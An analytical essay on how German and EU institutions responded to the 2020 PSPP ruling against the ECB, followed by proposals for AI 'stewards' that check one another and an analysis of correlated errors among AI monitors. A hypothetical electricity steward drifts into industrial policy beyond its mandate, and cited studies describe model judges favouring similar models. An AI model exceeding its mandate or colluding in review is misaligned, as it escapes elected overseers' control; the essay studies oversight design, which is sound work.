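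Wimmel does not think this was a conscientious review. The debate was scheduled for 30 minutes and began at half past seven in the evening. Fewer than a quarter of the members were present, too few for a quorum, but no party objected. No committee examined the resolution beforehand. The four-page text mostly summarised the ECB's account and did not discuss the effects on households, banks and firms that the judges had listed. Hans-Jürgen Thies, the dissenting Christian Democrat, complained that the redactions made an overall assessment impossible and that the newer papers mainly concerned the PEPP.

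Parliament had spent more time on the ruling itself. Its EU committee held a public hearing on 25 May and questioned the president of the Bundesbank on 17 June, but members did not yet have access to the confidential evidence at either meeting. Wimmel points out that they did not need to hurry once they had access, because the three-month deadline applied to the ECB's decision, not to parliament's review of it.

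The haste matters because the German court wanted elected bodies to take responsibility for the limits of EU power. A parliament that approves a justification within a week, in a nearly empty chamber, formally does so, but voters learn little about why members found the justification adequate.

### The order of April 2021

The complainants were not satisfied. On 24 July 2020 one group asked for the ECB's documents, but neither the government nor the Bundestag handed them over. On 5 August, as the transitional period ended, the group asked the German court to have them released. Another complainant wrote to the Bundesbank, which replied that three of the documents were still classified and that it would continue its purchases because it agreed with the government and parliament. He asked the court to order the Bundesbank to leave the programme.

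On 29 April 2021 the judges dismissed both applications. They held that an enforcement order can only enforce the original ruling, which concerned events up to 5 May 2020. The complainants were now challenging how the ECB, the government and the Bundestag had responded, and the court would have to analyse a new situation to judge that response. It told them they could start a new case. Both had insisted on seeking an enforcement order instead.

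The complainants had some reason to expect that they could seek an enforcement order. Wimmel records that Peter Huber, the justice responsible for preparing the PSPP case, told a newspaper in June 2020 that complainants who doubted the ECB's answer could apply for one. Huber was later one of the seven justices who signed the dismissal of their applications. Six of the seven had also decided the 2020 case, so a change of judges does not explain the court's restraint.

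The Federal Constitutional Court said in its summary of the order, *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment* (2021), that the applications would have failed anyway. The government and parliament have wide discretion over how to remedy a violation. They overstep it only if they do nothing, take plainly unsuitable measures, or take measures that fall far short of their aim. A hurried debate meets this standard, and the judges counted the four dissenting statements as evidence that a real debate had taken place.

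In 2021 the German Constitutional Court accepted that the ECB had carried out a proportionality assessment in June 2020, but expressly did not decide whether the assessment met the treaties' requirements "in every respect". The court was much more lenient than it had been in 2020, when it refused to accept the Court of Justice's review because that review looked only for manifest errors. It now required little more of the German government and parliament than that their response not be manifestly inadequate.

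The order also weakened the May 2020 threat against the Bundesbank, which had seemed automatic. The Federal Constitutional Court explained that the Bundesbank would have to leave the PSPP only if the court first found the official response inadequate. An opponent would therefore need a second full case to stop the purchases, and the original PSPP complaints had taken about five years.

### The Commission's case against Germany

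By then the dispute over the PSPP was over in practice, but the German court had not withdrawn its claim that it could reject a judgment of the Court of Justice. On 9 June 2021 the European Commission sent Germany a letter of formal notice, the first step in a procedure that can lead to a lawsuit before the Court of Justice. The Commission accused Germany of violating the primacy and uniform application of EU law, and called the ruling a serious precedent for other countries' courts.

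In EU infringement proceedings, a government answers for its country's judges, although it cannot instruct them. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2018, when it held France responsible for the Conseil d'État's failure to refer a question about tax law. A case against Germany over the PSPP ruling would have been more awkward, because the Court of Justice would have been judging a refusal to follow its own judgment, and no German minister could have overturned the constitutional court's decision in order to comply.

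The Commission closed the case on 2 December 2021 in return for formal commitments from the German government. Germany affirmed the primacy of EU law and recognised the Court of Justice's decisions as final and binding. It accepted that only that court can review the legality of EU acts, so complainants cannot challenge them before German courts. It also promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding.

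The German court was not a party to these commitments, so the government could promise only to try to fulfil them. The commitment about reviewing EU acts also contradicts the court's case law since 1993. The government does have some influence, since it can raise doubts about an EU measure early with the EU institutions, including the ECB, defend the measure more fully in court, and press the judges to refer a case to the European Court of Justice again. The Commission may also have thought that it had little more to gain. Twenty days later it opened proceedings against Poland over the Constitutional Tribunal's decisions, and it pursued those proceedings to a judgment.

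### Larger purchases under looser limits

The PEPP shows how little the ruling limited the ECB's purchases. The ECB announced it on 18 March 2020 with a ceiling of €750 billion. On 4 June, at the meeting where it defended the PSPP, the ECB added €600 billion, and on 10 December it added another €500 billion, bringing the ceiling to €1,850 billion. The PEPP also had looser rules than the PSPP.

| | PSPP | PEPP |
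|---|---|---|
| Limit on holdings | 33% of each issue and of each government's bonds | The 33% limit did not apply |
| Capital key | Guided purchases throughout | Guided the total, but purchases could deviate from it along the way |
| Shortest bonds | One year left to run | 70 days left to run |
| Greek government bonds | Excluded | Included by a special exception |

Critics noticed at once that the PEPP had relaxed the 33% limit and the capital key, the safeguards the German court had relied on most. Boehringer (2020), an AfD member of the Bundestag, argued in his statement *EU Corona Package* that the ECB was overstepping the court's limits, and announced a lawsuit. *Judicial control of the ECB*, by the campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille, said that the PEPP met the court's criteria even less than the PSPP did. Both describe the safeguards broadly correctly, but Boehringer exaggerated when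 he wrote that the programme had no minimum rating, since the ECB had waived its usual credit standard only for Greece. The 2020 ruling left open the separate legal question of whether a temporary emergency programme needs the same safeguards.

The ECB expanded the PEPP in June in response to weak inflation, not to defy the court. Inflation had fallen to 0.1% in May, and the ECB's staff projected only 1.3% for 2022. Lane argued that a temporary shock called for a temporary programme rather than a change to the existing ones. Using the PEPP also kept the extra purchases outside the German ruling, which did not cover pandemic measures. That may have made the programme more attractive to expand, but it cannot explain why the programme existed, because the ECB had created it seven weeks before the ruling.

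Even if the Bundesbank had fully complied with the ruling, monthly purchases would have changed little. When the wider programme ran at its regular pace of €20 billion a month, the Bundesbank bought about €4 billion of bonds a month under the PSPP. By Boehringer's figures, the Eurosystem had spent €440 billion under the PEPP by the end of July 2020. Its PEPP holdings had reached about €1,718 billion when net purchases ended in March 2022, an average increase of some €64 billion a month, so it could easily have replaced the missing German purchases. The order to sell existing holdings could have caused more disruption, because the Bundesbank held over €500 billion of PSPP bonds, but the judges had allowed many years for the sales.

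The PSPP's holdings grew from about €2.2 trillion at the time of the ruling to about €2.6 trillion in mid-2022. The ECB then stopped net purchases because inflation had passed 8% and it was about to raise interest rates.

The law may have had more effect on the PSPP's design than on its size. The ECB kept the 33% limit to the end, and when it wound down the PEPP, it did not extend that programme's flexibility to the PSPP. But the Court of Justice had also relied on the 33% limit in *Weiss*, so the ECB would have risked losing there as well as in the German court if it had dropped the limit. The German ruling therefore only partly explains why the ECB kept it.

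### Whether the ECB now gives better reasons

The German court had demanded an explanation, so the fairest test of its ruling is whether the ECB's explanations improved. The ECB had already used the word "proportionate" about the PSPP in 2015 and in the legal act creating the PEPP, six weeks before the ruling, so the word alone is not evidence of improvement. The June 2020 account differs because it shows that the Governing Council discussed particular harms, such as banks' weaker earnings and credit for unprofitable firms, and compared them with the benefits.

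The timing suggests that the ruling prompted this discussion. The council held it at its first monetary policy meeting after the judgment, having published no comparable weighing of the PSPP in the five years since the programme began. On 27 June 2020 Schnabel gave a speech in Germany whose title called the ECB's crisis policy "necessary, suitable and proportionate", which are the three steps of the German test.

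The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. In January 2020, more than three months before the ruling, the ECB announced that its strategy review would examine the side effects of its instruments. In the strategy it adopted in July 2021, it committed to evaluating the proportionality and potential side effects of its decisions as part of its regular analysis. ECB staff then published a long study of how well the bank's instruments had worked since 2014 and what side effects they had caused. Both steps are close to what the German judges wanted. The judgment did not start this work, though it may have given it more weight within the bank.

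The Transmission Protection Instrument of July 2022 goes further in one respect, because the ECB undertook to buy bonds under it only after judging that the purchases were proportionate to its primary objective. The ECB also set conditions for the countries it might help, including compliance with the EU's budget rules. The announcement contained no assessment of the effects on savers, house prices or weak firms. Until the ECB uses the instrument, nobody will know how thorough its proportionality assessment will be or how much of it will be published.

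Secrecy limits the value of any improvement. A member of the Bundestag who read the classified papers in 2020 could not tell voters what they contained, and the complainants could not contest them. If published reasons are meant to compensate for the ECB's distance from elections, as some defenders of the ruling argue, an assessment held in a secret records office compensates only partly.

### The German court's later cases

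The German court has not declared another EU act ultra vires. Its next large case concerned the EU's pandemic recovery fund, for which the Commission could borrow up to €750 billion at 2018 prices. Complainants argued that the treaties gave the EU no power to borrow on this scale. On 26 March 2021 the court stopped Germany's president from signing the law that approved the scheme, but it lifted the block within weeks.

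In December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints by six votes to one. Its *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022) sets out the judges' serious doubts. The EU had relied on a treaty article about exceptional difficulties, yet at least 37% of the money was for climate targets and €77.5 billion would top up existing programmes unrelated to the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the permitted borrowing exceeded the EU's annual budget. The judges nevertheless found the EU's reading of the treaties "at least tenable", the phrase the court had used about the ECB's 2012 plan. Because they saw no manifest breach, they did not refer the case to the Court of Justice. Justice Peter Müller dissented and wanted a referral.

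The judges wrote that an EU body manifestly exceeds its powers only when the measure "cannot be based on any serious legal point of view". The PSPP ruling would hardly have met this standard, since the Court of Justice had approved the programme in a reasoned judgment. In the recovery fund case, the judges could at least point to limits on the amount, period and purpose of the borrowing, and they warned that the EU may not borrow to finance its general budget. The complainants lost, but future opponents of EU borrowing can cite the judgment.

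The AfD's parliamentary group brought its own action over the same law, but the court dismissed it as inadmissible in October 2023 because the group had not shown that it was entitled to sue (Federal Constitutional Court, *Organklage der AfD-Bundestagsfraktion im Zusammenhang mit dem Eigenmittelbeschluss-Ratifizierungsgesetz*, 2023).

The court showed this restraint more clearly in February 2024, when it let Germany approve an EU requirement for the sort of electoral threshold it had twice struck down. It had rejected Germany's 5% threshold for European Parliament elections in 2011 and a 3% threshold in 2014, as unfair to small parties. The EU then agreed a rule that would require large member states to set a threshold of at least 2%. The satirical party Die PARTEI challenged Germany's approval of the rule, but the judges dismissed the challenge as inadmissible because the applicants had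 not adequately shown that the rule exceeded the EU's powers or violated Germany's constitutional identity.

The court also dismissed the PEPP cases, a constitutional complaint and an action between constitutional bodies. It published the ruling on 12 November 2026 (Bentzien, 2026, *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB*, Dow Jones report of the same date). The Eurosystem had stopped reinvesting the programme's proceeds at the end of 2024, so the ruling came almost two years after the last purchase. The judges did not decide whether the ECB had been entitled to drop the 33% limit.

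They did, however, make future challenges harder. The Federal Constitutional Court requires a complainant who alleges an ultra vires act to address what the relevant institutions have argued about the limits of EU powers. The views of the government, the Bundestag and sometimes the Bundesrat carry particular weight if these bodies have examined the measure in substance, including whether it exceeds the EU's powers. A complaint that does not address their reasoned position is inadmissible.

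Under this requirement, the views of the government and parliament are now an important factor in deciding whether an EU body exceeded its powers, even though voters who sue have to accuse both. A Bundestag majority that likes cheap government borrowing has a strong reason to find a bond-buying programme lawful. But only a substantive examination counts, so the government and parliament also have a reason to examine the programme properly. Much depends on how demanding the judges are. In 2021 they accepted the July 2020 review and found that the Bundestag had addressed the issue "substantially and genuinely".

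The new rule also helps the government keep its promise to the Commission to use all available means to prevent another ultra vires finding, since a careful written opinion defending an EU measure is now one of those means. Nothing suggests that the judges adopted the rule for that purpose. By 2026 most of the justices who decided the PSPP case had left the court, and their successors may simply have thought that the 2020 ruling went too far.

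### Failure, better reasons or avoidance

The 2020 judgment required an assessment of the ECB's bond purchases rather than a reduction in them, and the ECB supplied that assessment within a month. The ECB then bought more bonds than anyone had planned before the ruling, the Bundesbank took part throughout, and the judges who had threatened to stop it declined to do so. This can be read as the failure of a check, but a better argument for failure is that nobody independent has ever examined whether the assessment was sound. The ministry and the Bundestag, which wanted the dispute to end, approved it, and the court declined to look closely.

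A more favourable reading is that the ruling worked by forcing the ECB to give reasons. The account of the council's June 2020 meeting supports this, and the public admission that the side effects might one day exceed the benefits is useful because critics can hold the bank to it. But giving reasons restrains a central bank only if it sometimes changes course when those reasons turn out to be weak. In June 2020 the council approved the same monthly purchases as before the ruling, and no public evidence links a later change in the PSPP to the programme's side effects.

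The institutions' behaviour as a whole best fits a third explanation, that each of them avoided a decisive confrontation. The ECB responded to the German court's ruling without replying to the court directly, and the judges accepted the response without deciding whether it was good enough. The Commission settled for a promise that the German government could not guarantee. The court later dismissed the cases on the PEPP and the election threshold as inadmissible. No institution gave up its legal position. This explanation is compatible with some improvement in the ECB's reasoning, which was the easiest concession to make.

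A researcher could test these judgements by comparing the ECB's published accounts from before and after May 2020 and counting how often the council discusses specific harms, such as rising house prices or losses for savers. The minutes of the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England would be a useful comparison, because both also bought bonds on a large scale in 2020 but faced no such ruling. If the ECB's discussions became more detailed and theirs did not, the ruling would be a more likely cause. The ECB's strategy review could also explain the change, although the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own strategy at about the same time.

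Bond prices could show whether investors expected the ruling to constrain the ECB. If they did, Italian yields should have risen relative to German ones in May 2020, since Italy gained more from the purchases. Italian yields rose on the day of the ruling and then fell over the following weeks. But in those weeks the EU was negotiating its recovery fund and the ECB expanded the PEPP, so the fall is weak evidence about the ruling's effect. The publication of the enforcement order on 18 May 2021 would be a better test. If investors had still feared that the Bundesbank might have to sell its bonds, Italian yields should have dropped relative to German ones within hours.

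Only the ECB's internal papers can show whether the council considered a smaller or different programme because of the side effects. The bank normally opens its archives after thirty years, so the papers from the June 2020 meeting would be due in 2050. A clearer answer could come sooner if the ECB used the Transmission Protection Instrument. It would then have to judge whether buying particular countries' bonds was proportionate, and the Bundestag would have to decide how closely to examine that judgement. If a complainant answered the Bundestag's reasoning point by point, the German court would have far less room to dismiss the case as inadmissible.

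## The case for several AI stewards that check one another

In the PSPP dispute, a central bank and two courts could each obstruct the others, and voters could not remove any of them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose deliberately building a similar arrangement for AI systems that hold public authority.

An AI steward is an AI system with lasting authority over some public matter under a fixed mandate. A system that sets electricity tariffs is a steward if its tariffs apply unless somebody with special powers overrules it. A program that only gives engineers forecasts of electricity demand is not a steward, because the engineers still decide. The mandate sets the steward's goal and leaves it free to choose the means, as the inflation target does for the Bank of England.

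Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines "bounded superintelligent authority", which is close to a steward. A constitution limits the system to one field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override, suspend or dissolve it, and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost's system is far more capable than any human institution, but a steward need not be. Rost considers only a single system and suggests that several with different objectives may deserve separate treatment.

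### Why several rather than one

*Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts two ways AI could be safe. In a "singleton" world, one extremely powerful system is safe because its makers designed it well. In a "plural" world, almost everyone has access to capable AI, and safety comes from users and systems checking one another.

The usual argument for having several AI stewards is that nobody should stake everything on one design. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a centrally controlled system could fix one set of values permanently or expand beyond its original mission, that it would give attackers a single target, and that ruthless people would compete to run it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state with a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would upset the balance of power at home as well as abroad, and that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive.

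In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come more from diverse groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. If this also holds in government, a second system might notice side effects that a steward's forecasts left out. That is a reason to consult a second system, but it does not show that the second system should be able to block the first.

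Having several powerful AI systems creates its own risks. According to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a single system that stands to gain from seizing power could start a confrontation that draws in the others, and human factions might compete for a system's loyalty. Dividing legal authority is therefore not enough, because a system that reviewed a steward and also controlled power stations or payments would be the steward's rival as well as its reviewer.

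In much of this literature, many AI systems with different owners would compete somewhat as firms do. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which warns that its ideas are highly speculative, likewise describes a rough equilibrium among several AI systems. Stewards with assigned roles are a different idea. The PSPP dispute required one central bank, courts that could review it and national banks that carried out its purchases, and would not have arisen among rival central banks.

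### Proposals for dividing authority

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and businesses, and applies the American founders' separation of powers to all four. People can refuse to use an AI system, the state can ban it or keep a kill switch, and firms can limit its capabilities. The paper also proposes local vetoes over deployment, human override of high-stakes decisions, and oversight bodies that can compel evidence. An AI system's authority would expire unless someone renewed it, and some decisions, such as criminal sentences, could be closed to AI.

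The other actors' checks on AI work better than AI's checks on them. The article lists misinformation, price manipulation and the displacement of workers as ways AI can check the other actors. These can harm a government or a firm, but they give AI no lawful power to restrain one. Because the article treats AI mostly as a single actor, it doesn't explain how one AI system would restrain another, beyond recommending competition between public, private and open-source developers.

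*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides the work more finely. AI agents with different owners propose rules and vote on them, ordinary software carries the rules out, and humans judge what happens. The agents write their rules as programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that anyone can inspect. Only humans can amend the founding rules, so the agents decide what work gets done but not the standards for judging it. Ordinary software has one advantage over the Bundesbank in carrying out decisions, because people can read its instructions in advance. But it cannot detect that a correctly worded order serves an improper purpose unless somebody has anticipated that kind of abuse.

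The political economist Andrew Hall is more concerned with who enforces such limits. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he calls the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models thoughtful, but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. Hall wants an enforcer the company cannot dismiss and amendments it does not control. As a first step, he proposes an outside board of five to seven members, possibly with the power to delay a model's release by 90 days while independent experts review it.

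Hall's example of a limit that held is England after 1688, when the Crown needed Parliament's approval for major changes in taxes or loan terms. The Crown had good reason to comply because Parliament financed the state and could credibly threaten to remove the monarch.

He also cites the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its content decisions, as a body with contractual independence. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, uses the same board as an example of failure. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the company's speech rules without consulting the board. Both have a point, because a company may be unable to dismiss its overseer and still decide what the overseer can review. The German court was better placed because its jurisdiction came from the Basic Law, and the ECB had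 no say in it.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, had earlier proposed a court for disputes about AI. Citizens would help draft an AI constitution and then ratify it, and developers would have to train powerful models on it. Anyone who believed an AI system had violated the constitution could go to the AI Court, whose rulings would build up into case law. Abiri thinks developers cannot constantly retrain models already in use, so the rulings would mainly shape later ones. A court with the same limit might have influenced the ECB's next bond-buying programme, but it could hardly have stopped the PSPP.

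### The PSPP case as a design

No published work appears to apply the PSPP case to AI, so the comparison that follows is original and untested.

| In the PSPP case | Among AI stewards |
|---|---|
| The ECB, with price stability as its main objective | A steward with a fixed mandate |
| The German court, which declared the ECB's decisions ultra vires | A reviewing steward that decides only whether an act is within the mandate |
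| The Bundesbank, which carried out purchases | A separate operator that can decline to carry out an act |
| The proportionality assessment that the court found missing | A duty to give reasons, including side effects |
| The transitional period of up to three months | A delay before the operator's refusal takes effect |
| The government and the Bundestag, which had to seek an assessment | Elected bodies that receive the ruling and must respond to it |

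The table leaves out the Court of Justice. A designer can avoid a dispute between two final courts by appointing a single reviewer, but nobody could correct that reviewer if it became too lenient, as the German court said the Court of Justice had. A human appeal panel would help if the rules made its decision final.

The separate operator matters most, as the Bundesbank did in 2020. A ruling against an AI steward would achieve little if the steward controlled the systems needed to enforce it. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests one way to keep those controls separate from the steward. Authorities would give AI agents access to tools, keep the power to withdraw that access, and prepare to deny service in high-risk situations. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025)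 justifies refusal using the principle of resistance in Reformation political thought.

The duty to give reasons needs more care with an AI steward than with a central bank. The Federal Constitutional Court wanted documents showing that the ECB had weighed the side effects of its bond purchases. An AI system can produce a thousand pages of such documents in minutes, even after it has acted, so their length and polish are weak evidence that it weighed anything beforehand. The steward should therefore have to publish its reasons before it acts and include predictions that others can check. If it forecasts that a new tariff will shorten power cuts by six minutes a year, the reviewer can later check whether that happened.

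Hall's 90 days and the German court's three months are almost the same length, but Hall's board would hold back a new model during the review, while the German court let the bond purchases continue. The better approach depends on whether the action can be undone. The Eurosystem could sell its bonds later, but a factory that closes because of a bad tariff may never reopen. A sensible rule would let reversible acts continue and stop irreversible ones at once. Ruan and Zhang include automatic freezes that stop suspect work without waiting for a human, which would suit a steward that makes thousands of decisions in three months.

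### An electricity steward that drifts into industrial policy

Suppose a country puts an AI steward in charge of its electricity supply, with a mandate to keep expected shortages below three hours a year at the lowest cost. The steward sets tariffs and decides the order in which new factories connect to the grid. A public grid company, run by people, carries out the steward's decisions. A different developer built the reviewing steward, and parliament pays for it.

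At first the steward offers a discount to any factory that agrees to switch off when power is short, which is plainly electricity policy. Two years later it starts charging battery makers €60 per megawatt-hour and steelworks €90, on the grounds that cheap batteries will make shortages rarer. A steelworks that uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year pays €15 million more than a battery factory that uses the same amount. The steward also moves battery makers to the front of the queue for connections.

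This can happen even if the steward is well designed. Its mandate obliges it to prevent shortages, and parliament may have put off deciding which industries to support. Tucker (2022) describes a similar tension in central banking as the "Only Game in Town" problem. Elected politicians have wide powers and few legal obligations, while central bankers have limited powers and a legal duty to pursue their mandate, so the central bank is likely to step in when politicians hold back.

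The dispute could then go through these steps:

1. A steelworks complains to the reviewing steward, which asks for the reasons behind the tariff. The electricity steward had forecast that the tariff would cut expected shortages from 2.9 to 2.8 hours a year. It had not considered the effect on steelmaking or any alternative.
2. The reviewer rules that the steward has not shown that the tariff is within its mandate. It does not decide whether the country should make more batteries. The steward has 90 days to justify the tariff in a new decision.
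3. During those 90 days, the grid company keeps charging the higher price but sets aside the disputed part, about €3.7 million for this steelworks. It signs no connection contracts that depend on the new queue.
4. The energy minister and parliament receive the ruling and must respond in public. They can defend the tariff, oppose it or pass an industrial policy of their own.
5. The steward publishes a new assessment, which now includes an alternative. Extending the old discount to more factories would cut shortages to 2.5 hours, whichever industry they belonged to.
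6. The reviewer finds that a milder measure would work better. On day 90 the grid company returns to the old tariff and refunds the steelworks.

The power stays on because the grid company refuses only the tariff and still follows the steward's instructions about which power stations to run. If parliament wants a battery industry, it can pay for one from the budget, where voters can see the cost and vote out the people who approved it.

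The process could fail at the last step if the reviewer never rules on the new assessment, much as the German court never fully ruled on the ECB's. If silence counts as approval, the electricity steward benefits from a slow or overloaded reviewer, but if it counts as refusal, the reviewer can block anything by doing nothing. Refusal is the safer default for a new tariff because the old tariff still works. However, an emergency order to cut demand on a freezing night should stand until somebody rules against it.

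The case is harder if the battery tariff really is the best way to prevent shortages, and would cut them to one hour. The steward could justify every step, but it would still be choosing which industries grow. De Boer and van 't Klooster's objection to the ECB applies here too, because no elected body would have authorised that choice. A reviewer that checks only the mandate cannot solve this problem. Step 4 at least requires elected politicians to take a position, though they may endorse whatever the steward has done.

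### Who may change the mandate

Suppose the electricity steward serves ten regions, which must all agree to any change to its mandate. Each region has a 90% chance of supporting the correction of a real mistake, and a 50% chance of supporting a harmful change that one industry has lobbied for. If the regions decide independently, the chances of each change passing are as follows.

| Regions that must agree | Correction passes | Harmful change passes |
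|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% |
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 38% |

Unanimity protects almost completely against capture, but it leaves about two in three mistakes uncorrected. Requiring only eight regions to agree corrects nearly all mistakes but lets through about one in eighteen harmful changes. Real regions would influence one another and bargain, as EU governments do, so the exact figures matter less than how many more mistakes go uncorrected when all ten regions must agree. Unanimity makes sense mainly where a harmful change would be disastrous or permanent.

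A mandate can change even when amendments are blocked, because pressure for change leads to new interpretations of the existing text, as it did at the ECB. The ECB at least announces its programmes, whereas an AI steward could shift its reading of "lowest cost" across thousands of small tariff decisions, none of which looks like a new policy. Its developer could also change that reading overnight by replacing the underlying model, without changing the mandate's text.

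Replacing the model is like replacing every judge on a court at once, so it should also need approval. The reviewer could give the old and new models the same few hundred past cases and publish every case they decide differently. Abiri's proposed collection of precedents would be useful for this.

It should also be easier to reverse an interpretation of the mandate than to amend the mandate, unlike in the EU. The ten regions could let any six reject an interpretation that widens the steward's powers, but require eight to widen the mandate. Politicians might abuse the easier rule, for example by stopping the steward from raising prices before an election. A rejection should therefore take effect only after a year or more, unless the reviewer has also found the interpretation unlawful. The easier rule should not apply to the reviewer's own powers, because a majority could then free the steward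 from review by narrowing them.

When a mandate expires by default, the people who want to keep it have to act, rather than those who want to end it. Stanger describes a "Kami", a small AI system that serves one community, an idea she takes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. In her example, a county historical society uses a Kami to answer questions about local records. The Kami's charter lasts three years, its computing power is capped, and it is retired unless the society's board votes to keep it. Under such a rule, a mistake in a mandate outlasts the term only if enough people vote to renew the mandate.

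The majority needed for renewal still matters. If eight of the ten regions must agree to renew the electricity steward, any three can insist on changes first. Requiring unanimity protects the existing mandate against amendment, but it would make renewal less certain. If each region had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the steward would lapse about 40% of the time. A single region could also threaten to block renewal unless it got cheaper power.

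Expiry also works only if people can manage without the steward. When the historical society's Kami retires, the deeds and newspapers are still there, but a country that has dismissed its human grid controllers would have to renew its electricity steward on almost any terms. The German court had a similar fear about ending the PSPP. For expiry to be credible, the grid company would need enough trained staff to take over, and they would have to hold yearly practice runs without the steward. That is expensive, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut it.

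Timing may matter as much as the voting rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will hold power. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might both promise to share its benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it. After one country wins, it no longer has that reason to share.

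This is an argument for setting limits on AI stewards early, when unanimous agreement may still be possible. But that is also when people know least about stewards and are most likely to write a mandate they will regret. The best compromise is probably to require unanimity for the few rules that protect the checks, such as the reviewer's independence and the operator's right to refuse. Eight of the ten regions could amend the rest of the mandate, which would expire every few years unless the same majority renewed it.

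## Whether AI stewards would be independent enough to check one another

The dispute over the PSPP arose because three institutions examined the same bond purchases and did not all think alike. Different politicians had chosen their members. The German judges were bound by the Basic Law, while the ECB and the Court of Justice were bound by the EU treaties. The ECB relied mainly on economists, and the courts relied mainly on lawyers. Each institution also needed others to carry out its decisions. The ECB, for example, needed the Bundesbank. The three were never fully independent of one another, since the German government had a say in appointments to both EU institutions, but they were independent enough for the German court to reach a conclusion that the other two rejected.

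The dependence on others would be the easiest part for AI stewards to copy. In the electricity example, a grid company run by people keeps control of the switches, which works only while those people decide for themselves whether to obey the steward. If they ask an AI system that uses the same model as the steward, the company provides little independent check.

Parliament can easily give AI stewards separate loyalties on paper by directing one to prevent power shortages and another to enforce the limits on the first. Separate appointment is harder to achieve in substance. Even if Parliament buys the reviewing steward from a different company, AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, as if every candidate for the ECB and both courts had attended the same university. Separate professions may be harder still, because an AI "lawyer" and an AI "economist"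 can be the same model with different instructions.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two AI checkers review a steward's acts, and each misses 10% of the violations. How many violations both miss depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 when a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when they miss exactly the same violations. If each misses a share p, the share that both miss is:

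p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second follows from the definition of correlation. When both checkers have the same error rate p, their correlation is the overlap beyond chance divided by its maximum, p(1 − p). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general version for checkers with different error rates.

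A second checker with a veto can also block sound acts that the first would have allowed. If two checkers each wrongly veto 5% of sound acts, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of sound acts.

| Correlation of errors | Violations both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches | Sound acts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9.75% |
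| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 6.0% |

If 20 of every 1,000 acts are violations, a single checker lets 2 through and blocks 49 sound acts. An independent second checker stops 1.8 more violations and blocks 47 more sound acts, or about 26 for each additional violation stopped. At a correlation of 0.8, the second checker stops only 0.36 more violations and blocks about 9 more sound acts, the same ratio. Whatever the correlation, the second checker's veto is therefore worth having if a violation does more than 26 times as much harm as the loss of a sound act. The danger of a high correlation is that parliament will overestimate how much protection the second checker adds.

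### Whether different models make different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would produce some overlap among people too. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

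Models also tend to favour other models that make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine models graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers could not prove that similarity caused the favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse. If it did, a steward reviewing a tariff might accept a flawed justification because it would have made the same mistake.

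Adding more checkers helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

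9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same quality. On this and two similar tests, Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was equivalent to between four and six independent votes. The human estimate is rougher because Kohli calculated it from pooled answers instead of tracking individuals. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.46, so requiring AI checkers to give reasons would not by itself make them more independent.

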